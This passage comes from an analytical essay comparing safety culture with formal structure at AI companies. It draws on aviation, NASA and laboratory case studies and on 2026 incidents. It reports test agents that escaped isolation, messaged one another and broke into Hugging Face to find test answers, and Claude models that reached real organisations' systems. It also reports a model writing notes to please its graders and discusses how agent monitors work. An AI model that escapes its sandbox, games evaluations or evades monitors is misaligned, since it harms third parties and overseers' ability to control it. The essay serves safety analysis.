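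She may also see dangers before anyone has written a rule about them. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work. The company threw away three days of training and changed the exercises, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The notes were as ambiguous as the engineer's failed test, but in this case staff acted on them. A rule written in January would probably not have covered them.

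Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

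Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, describe researchers inside the company as a "frontline defense" in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They call the freedom to raise concerns without fear, together with well-defined procedures, "an essential safety mechanism".

None of these people wants to abolish formal controls. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules about working with outside experts. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and wants regulators to be able to block a release or a training run. The most defensible claim for substitution is therefore only that committed staff can protect the public where rules do not yet apply.

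### Why sincere belief can fail

People who fear AI may decide that it is safest for their own company to build it first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to win a race. The more the teams disliked the idea of a rival winning, the more risk they took. A team that is sincerely worried about AI may dislike that idea more than a greedy team does.

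Suppose two companies are equally careful, but each believes the other is careless. Each estimates the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it works carefully and finishes first, 10% if it hurries and finishes first, and 20% if its rival finishes first. A company that works carefully has an even chance of finishing first, so it estimates the risk at 12.5% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%). If it hurries, it expects an 80% chance of finishing first, and its estimate falls to 12% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%). Both companies therefore hurry, and neither gains a lead. If each is right about the risk from its own work, the actual risk is 10%, compared with 5% if both had worked carefully.

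Some journalists think Anthropic reasons this way. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes Jasmine Sun of *The New York Times*, who writes that Amodei seems convinced humanity's survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI first. But he admits the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety. Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent from second place, so he needs a separate argument for being first.

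Like-minded people can also share blind spots. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations attract, select and keep people who resemble one another. Discussion may then make them more alike. When David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss politics in small groups from their own city, the groups' opinions became more extreme and more uniform. Employees of an AI company who agree that their work is dangerous may come to agree on where the danger lies, and stop looking for it elsewhere.

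Equity gives employees a financial reason to believe that their company is safe. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion after its shares began trading in November. That is about $44 million each on average, or about $17 million at most if the total includes the founders' stakes. Even a small volume bonus led Indian loan officers to rate the same loans as safer. A catastrophe would also wipe out the value of the shares, but that gives employees a reason for caution only if they believe in the danger. Some employees do resist the incentive. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", resigned in September 2026 before his equity vested.

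Finally, people often fail to act on what they believe. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. No published study appears to compare the views on risk of employees at AI companies with how they respond to a warning, but an employee who worries about AI's future risks can still dismiss a current alert as a software fault.

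### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff helped defeat the company's most powerful formal control, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. The board had dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, led the effort to remove him, according to Fortune (May 2024). Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within five days.

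The staff had reasons for this unrelated to indifference to risk. The directors had explained themselves badly, and many employees thought the company would collapse. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, its power to dismiss him depended in practice on the staff's consent. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that allies of Altman have since filled the board and that the inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report.

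Many of the people at OpenAI who were most worried about risk left in 2024. The year before, the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to *The New Yorker*. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). That August, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks. The team's members believed in their work, but they could not make OpenAI provide the computing power it had promised.

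The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to complain. At an AI company, each such departure leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

Resigning can still have some effect. After Coxon left Anthropic, Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). But a former employee cannot see new test results or stop a training run.

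Staff who stay and complain may be ignored. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report, based on five people familiar with the matter, that concerns about OpenAI's security had reached its executives and board over several years. OpenAI began a large reorganisation to improve security only in August 2026, after its own models had got into its internal systems.

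Employees may also stop complaining if they are unsure what the company allows. OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for speaking out, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers say they followed the norms of the time and never received a written explanation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if the researchers' former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outside experts, as the three claim, they may be less useful as a safeguard even if they believe in the risk as strongly as ever. Whistleblower laws protect only certain kinds of report.

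### The pause pledge and the staff letter

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version, 3.0, relies partly on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic hopes the list will help its departments coordinate on work that needs the whole company.

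This is close to a real case of substitution, because the company gave up a prohibition and kept goals that depend on people wanting to reach them. The usual defence, that a careful company which stops alone hands the lead to a careless one, may be true, but the same reasoning leads both companies in the example above to hurry. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's employees had become less worried by February, so their belief evidently did not protect the pledge.

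The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the institute's grades more than its finding about pledges, which anyone can check against the companies' published policies.

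That summer, employees at several companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatures from OpenAI. Anthropic reports that many of its employees and some senior leaders signed a letter asking for greater coordination on the pace of development. The company itself called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

The letter is good evidence that concern about AI risk is widespread among the people building AI. But it also gives some reason to doubt that companies can rely on that concern, because the signatories wanted companies to coordinate. A person who thinks the whole field is moving too fast cannot fix this by being conscientious at one company. Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is also much easier than being the one person who stops an evaluation.

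### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The tests used agents, copies of a model that carry out long computer tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated systems, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to look for test answers.

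In Anthropic's case, which was simpler, an outside organisation was running similar tests on Claude models, and somebody had left an internet connection open. The models got into the systems of three real organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff appear to have believed | The warning signs did not require them to stop the tests | The test systems had no internet connection |
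| What was missing or misconfigured | Monitoring and safeguards that the company used elsewhere, and clear rules for passing on warnings | The isolation of the test systems, with no adequate second layer of protection |
| Main repairs | Compulsory monitoring, stronger isolation, rules on who can stop or restart a run | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, checks before each test, live monitoring |

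OpenAI's staff did notice trouble, as the case for belief would predict. In late May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled that failure did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had the service repaired and the tests resumed, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

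A more worried person on call might have stopped the evaluation in June, but the fault lay largely in poor communication. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the warning never reached the group that made the decisions in July, so its members could not have acted on it however much they feared AI.

OpenAI also had software that checked the models' written reasoning for misconduct, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That version may have benefited from what the company learned afterwards, but the agents often described what they were doing openly, so even a cruder monitor might have caught them.

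One of OpenAI's fixes shows what a rule can add to staff belief in AI risk. When responders receive one of the most severe alerts, the company now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop. The new rule reverses that default, so a relaxed responder and an anxious one should do the same thing.

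Anthropic's case is harder to explain by a lack of concern. In April its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though no public incident had forced it to. Yet the first break-in happened that month and went unnoticed for roughly three months. The company began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Anthropic writes that its security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The effort was large and sincere, but hardly anyone seems to have looked at evaluations, which looks like a shared blind spot.

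Two other lapses at Anthropic fit the same pattern. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Few companies talk about biological weapons as much as Anthropic does, yet its filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build them did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

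Nearly all the repairs are formal, though public reports may exaggerate this because a company can announce a new monitor or a 30-minute rule much more easily than a change in what its staff regard as normal. There is also little evidence about what staff believe. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's. OpenAI's own account is the only source for what the on-call team thought in June. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and has documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents.

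### Did belief make the disclosures and pauses possible?

Defenders of staff belief can reply that a more cynical company would have hidden these incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. Anthropic reported its three incidents a week after it began reviewing 141,000 test runs. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google did not disclose similar break-ins from May until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

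The comparison partly supports the reply, but all three companies acted only after outside prompting. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Staff belief in AI risk may have made the companies more candid about what they found, but it did not lead them to find it promptly.

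The evidence on pauses is better. After the incidents, OpenAI paused training on the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while Anthropic suspended some evaluations and the riskier parts of its training. Fear of lawsuits could explain those decisions, since state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI, but it explains less about what Anthropic did before the summer. In April, two months after it discarded the three days of training, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also had a commercial motive, since a model that learns to cheat is a worse product, but few outsiders would have known if it had carried on.

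Staff may also have influenced a release. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised. However, the halt came after two months of bad publicity. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, still resigned soon afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI's method of finding problems by trial and error guarantees periodic failures.

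The strongest example came at the end of November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its policy no longer contained the pledge to pause, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is only weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

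A company's decision to pause after dropping its promise to do so is good evidence that its leaders' concern is real. But they chose the length of the delay themselves and will decide in January whether the model is ready. If they had chosen one week, or no delay at all, outsiders would have had no promise to hold them to.

Amodei's proposals show how competition can limit the precautions a company takes voluntarily, even when its leader believes in AI risk. He wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help to develop its successor. Anthropic will try 14 days, which is at most about a quarter of what he, as its chief executive, thinks the law should require. The difference is understandable, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart and a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose much of its lead.

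Staff belief could also weaken Anthropic's formal controls in a dispute. An independent trust appoints four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust over a safety decision, such as whether to delay a model for more tests. Employees who trusted the founders' judgement might do so believing they were right, as most of OpenAI's staff probably did in 2023.

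OpenAI has meanwhile turned some of its caution into procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule that group. If the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra have left by the time the next model is ready, the safety review will still take place, but if leaders keep that power, they could release the model against the group's advice.

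## Does culture suit safety-critical AI research better than an organisation chart?

Culture is better than an organisation chart at helping AI researchers notice dangers that no rule covers, but structure is better at stopping the work once somebody has noticed. For example, investigators blamed NASA's culture for the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, yet their main organisational remedy was an independent authority over the shuttle's technical standards. The case for structure is also growing, because AI agents now do much of the research and human habits do not govern them directly.

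Nobody appears to have compared AI developers that rely on culture with similar ones that rely on structure. The following judgements are therefore inferences from the nature of the work:

- Many hazards are not yet known, which favours culture. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tara Behrend of Michigan State University describes risk management as imagining possible futures. A company can order its staff to hold a meeting about this, but it cannot order them to be curious.
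- There are few past accidents to learn from, which favours both. People who have never seen an accident easily come to believe that their work is safe, so a company needs staff who take near misses seriously. It also needs somebody whose job is to collect them.
- Teams are fluid, which favours structure. When people change projects, an informal understanding between two colleagues disappears, but a written rule about who owns a risk can survive.
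- Companies grow fast, which also favours structure. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, half its staff have been there for less than a year. A newcomer can read a rule on the first day but needs months to pick up a culture.
- Researchers make risky decisions inside experiments, which mostly favours culture. Somebody may give a model access to more tools on a Tuesday afternoon, long before a release committee meets. Structure helps here only if it is part of the tools, such as software that blocks internet access until a second person approves it.
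- Competition is strong, which favours structure, preferably imposed from outside. A rival's launch puts pressure on everyone in the company at once, including the people who would normally object.

### High-reliability organisations

The main theory in favour of culture comes from studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with remarkably few disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a power company with a nuclear plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft take off and land in quick succession on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is young, and sailors move on soon after they have mastered their jobs. La Porte's team found that the formal hierarchy ran the routine work. When the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem,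 and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such findings into five practices in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure means treating a small fault as a possible sign of a large one.
- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the first convenient explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations means that leaders keep up with what is happening in the work itself.
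- Commitment to resilience means preparing to contain mistakes and recover from them.
- Deference to expertise means letting the people who know most decide, whatever their rank.

The engineer's colleagues lack the first two, since they assume that a test which fails once and passes twice is faulty. Weick and Sutcliffe retell how a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they commended him at a ceremony, where every newcomer watching learned that people who report their own mistakes are praised.

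Aircraft carriers and research laboratories both have high staff turnover, and in both the person who understands a problem may be junior. But a carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and knows what a good landing looks like. The danger is close and visible, and a mistake usually shows within seconds. An AI researcher is often doing something for the first time, does not know what the right result would be, and may never meet the people a mistake would harm. Carrier crews are probably more like the staff who monitor training runs and respond to alerts, because that work does repeat.

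Aircraft carriers are also a poor example of culture without structure, because they have ranks, written procedures and constant drills, and a formal rule gives junior sailors the power to stop a landing.

### The objections of Perrow and Sagan

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however good their people are. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee (complexity), and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). Wasil and colleagues, who proposed safety cases for AI, cite Perrow and think complex systems like advanced AI are especially hard to govern for this reason.

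Perrow also thought that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires strict central orders because there is no time to investigate. La Porte's carriers are a partial answer to this conflict, since their crews switched between the two ways of organising.

Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled. When an experiment gives a strange result, researchers can usually wait a few days before dealing with it. If that is still true of AI research, people in a good risk culture have time to raise a problem and respond to it. It is probably becoming less true, because an agent connected to other computers can do a great deal in a few days.

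The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, although the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation had seemed to support high-reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order to launch, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

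In this case the alarm system, installed for safety, created the danger. Sagan also objected that leaders have goals besides safety, and that members of a close-knit organisation may hide its mistakes out of loyalty. The objection about loyalty matters most for culture, because the training that makes people careful can also make them protective of the organisation. An AI company whose staff are proud of its reputation for safety could have this problem.

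Both theories are hard to refute. A follower of Perrow can say of any safe organisation that its accident has not happened yet, and La Porte's team can reply to Sagan that no weapon went off. La Porte's team also chose organisations with good records. To show that the five practices cause safety, researchers would have to find out how many organisations with the same practices had disasters anyway.

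### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem because space shuttles had kept returning despite them for 22 years. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket. The review before the next launch only restated earlier assessments. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the team managing the flight looked up the review's reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

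A group of engineers asked for pictures of the space shuttle Columbia's wing after foam hit it. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that might have shown it. The accident investigation board thought this reversed the proper burden of proof, since managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. The engineers also relied on a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was meant for.

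The board called this a broken safety culture, and the label fits. But much of what it found was structural:

- The shuttle programme paid for its own safety oversight. The more money a programme had, the more safety work it could "buy" from the staff who were supposed to check it.
- One official held four posts that crossed the boundaries between the programme, a NASA centre and headquarters. He had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.
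- The programme had accumulated exceptions. NASA listed 4,222 hazards in which the failure of a component could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. Nobody had reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

NASA also had an anonymous reporting system, yet the board's interviews suggested that dissent rarely got far up the hierarchy.

The board considered both theories of accidents and found neither entirely adequate. It thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA needed, and it accepted the warning from Perrow's side that extra layers of protection can make a system more complex and so less safe. It then weighed three options for NASA. The first was to improve policies and procedures, which might improve the culture but had "critical limitations". The second was to ground the shuttle. The third was to change the structure that controlled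 the technology, which the board thought had the best chance of success.

The board's model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its engineers who own the technical requirements do not answer to the managers concerned with cost and schedule. Its leaders also ask for minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, managers have to find the weaknesses themselves. The programme had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's 1986 Challenger accident. The Navy had both this separation of authority and these habits, so the comparison cannot show whether structure or culture kept the reactors safe.

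The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks whether US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The board credited independent checking for the difference, but the two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

According to the recommendation published by Spaceflight Now, only the technical authority would be able to waive technical standards. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, receive its funding directly from headquarters, and decide "what is and is not an anomalous event". This power addresses the cultural failure directly, because the shuttle programme could no longer have decided for itself that foam was normal. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told the aviation press, "The programme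 should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Warwick). The board still wanted a culture of learning alongside the new authority.

### How the remedy fared

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer before shuttles flew again in July 2005. In 2006 Michael Griffin, NASA's new administrator, replaced it with one that ran through the engineering directors at NASA's centres, who were closer to the work but still outside the programmes' chain of command.

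Its hardest public test came that June. Foam had come off the tank again on the first flight after the accident. At the review before the second flight, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned another part of the foam. Griffin overruled them, and the flight went well. Neither man had appealed, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged.

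This was an improvement on 2003, because the objection reached Griffin before the launch and he had to overrule it openly. But the independent engineers did not make the final decision, so the public's protection still depended on one leader's judgement. The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated Challenger, as warning that escaping catastrophe once does not guarantee escaping it again.

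The shuttle made 22 flights between the Columbia accident and its retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. If that rate had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%, so the record is only weak evidence that the remedy worked.

### Two accidents in biological laboratories

For some purposes, a research laboratory is a better comparison for AI research than NASA, which flew the same few vehicles many times. In June 2014 a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them. After 24 hours nothing had grown on the test plates, and the samples went to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, a colleague found bacteria growing on plates still in the incubator. Dozens of staff may have been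 exposed, though none fell ill.

A stronger willingness to speak up would probably not have prevented this, because the scientist believed the test had shown the samples were safe. In its report that July, the CDC identified the main failing as the lack of an approved written plan that senior scientists had reviewed. A reviewer who knew how long anthrax can take to grow might have caught the error in a few minutes. The equivalent in AI research is a researcher from another team who reads the plan for a risky experiment before it starts.

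The CDC disclosed a different failure at the same time. One of its influenza laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where chickens died. The recipients told the CDC laboratory in May, but the agency's leaders did not hear until July. That delay was partly a matter of culture, although a reporting deadline would also have helped.

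The CDC's response, like NASA's, was largely structural. It closed both laboratories temporarily, stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories, and later appointed a senior official for laboratory safety who reported to the director.

More rules can also do harm. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an online post about safety practices at AI companies, suggests that laboratories separate the rules that definitely matter from those that exist to protect someone from blame, because people otherwise learn to ignore all of them.

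### The structural case and the cultural case for AI companies

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives the most detailed structural proposal. It puts research leads and product managers in the first line; risk, legal and compliance staff in the second; and internal auditors in the third. The EU's code later assigned the lines in much the same way.

Two of his points matter for research companies. He would generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety or ethics teams, which rarely see risk management as their responsibility. He also notes that directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee, so they need an ally inside it. Outside auditors cannot fully fill that role, because they may lack context and see the company only at intervals.

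Schuett argues that this structure would reveal safety practices that seem sound but do not work, and risks that nobody is responsible for, such as a problem that two teams each assume the other is handling. He admits that his case is theoretical, because he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did. This finding is about perceived risk, and the companies may have differed in how they chose which units to audit.

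David Manheim makes the case for culture in *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be*, which summarises his preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. He argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety, as happened when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards, in his view, can help people who do care to do better.

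Manheim is pessimistic about AI companies developing such a culture. Pilots and nuclear operators face their hazards every day, while AI's worst risks are rare, lie in the future and mostly fall on other people. Other industries build their cultures on routines such as checklists, which suit familiar dangers better than new ones. AI companies also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that value speed. His complaint that companies do not hire people who care about safety seems too sweeping now that hundreds of their employees have called for a slower pace. His point about routines is stronger, and it identifies the biggest difference between AI research and aircraft carrier operations.

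The two proposals conflict less than their titles suggest. Schuett answers the objection that able and willing people matter more than the lines-of-defence model by arguing that both are necessary and neither is sufficient. Manheim recommends risk analysis, audits and red-teaming (paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), all of which need formal roles.

Manheim and Schuett differ over what should come first. Manheim thinks audits are most useful once a company already prioritises safety, though before then they could still make a company's lack of safety common knowledge. Schuett expects auditors to find at least some problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, if they are able and willing to look.

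The Columbia disaster supports Schuett on this point. NASA's launch reviews had become the box-ticking that Manheim fears, partly because safety staff depended on the programme for money and information. People in that position may care a great deal about safety and still approve the launch. An AI company would therefore be mistaken to wait for a good culture before making its safety staff independent, because dependence can itself produce a bad culture.

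Manheim's concern still applies to what happens next. Even an independent risk officer depends on the engineer's team to mention the failed test, and Schuett acknowledges the criticism that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show.

### When agents do the research

Both proposals assume that people do the work, which is only partly true at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, this means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with staff on more than 90% of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous. These are Anthropic's own figures from a prototype index, so the trend deserves more trust than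 the exact percentages.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking each decision for ten seconds would take over 16,000 full-time staff, about three times the company's workforce. An automated monitor therefore screens every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

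A second system looks for problems afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, reach a person.

Human culture cannot directly govern the work done by AI agents. An agent does not worry about its career or notice a manager's impatience with delays. Its habits come mostly from training, and thousands of copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, whereas a team of people usually includes someone who sees things differently. Agents can also influence one another, as they did in messages before the Hugging Face break-in. The controls that apply to every action are permissions, isolation and monitors, which are all structural. This is an inference from how the work is organised, since nobody has yet measured how well a company's culture carries over to its agents.

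Agents also tighten the coupling that worried Perrow. A person can discuss doubts about an experiment over lunch, but an agent may have finished the experiment by then. An automatic block can stop the agent in time, but it adds another complex part that can fail, like the alarm in Wisconsin.

Culture still matters among the people who run these controls. They decide what the monitor should block, how carefully to read the 50 transcripts and whether to stop work over a strange one. They may be short of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. A reviewer with a long queue and a deadline faces much the same pressure as the engineer the afternoon before a launch.

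A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Staff could find out by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops. This requires somebody who suspects that the monitor has faults, an attitude Weick and Sutcliffe call preoccupation with failure. It also requires somebody with the authority to pause the agents if the monitor does have faults. Outsiders could help too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees.

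### Which measure for which failure

The matches below are judgements drawn from these cases, and no AI company has published a test of them.

| Kind of failure | Measure likeliest to catch it | Culture or structure? |
|---|---|---|
| An odd result that no rule covers | Colleagues who report small failures and see others thanked for it | Culture |
| A known danger that people have come to regard as normal, like the foam | A group outside the project that decides what counts as an anomaly | Structure |
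| A mistaken safety test that its designer trusts, like the anthrax plates | Review of the written plan by an expert from another team | Structure |
| Bad news that people are reluctant to pass on | Managers who welcome it, with a reporting deadline as a backstop | Both, culture first |
| A risk that two teams each leave to the other | A named owner for each risk, and auditors who look for gaps | Structure |
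| A safety procedure that staff complete without thinking | Staff who understand its purpose and ask to change it when it fails | Culture |
| A launch that everyone in charge wants | A veto held by someone whose pay and budget the launch team does not control | Structure |
| A harmful action that an agent completes in seconds | Limited permissions and a monitor that blocks the action automatically | Structure |
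| A monitor with a blind spot | Staff who try to defeat it, and outside evaluators who repeat the attempt | Both |
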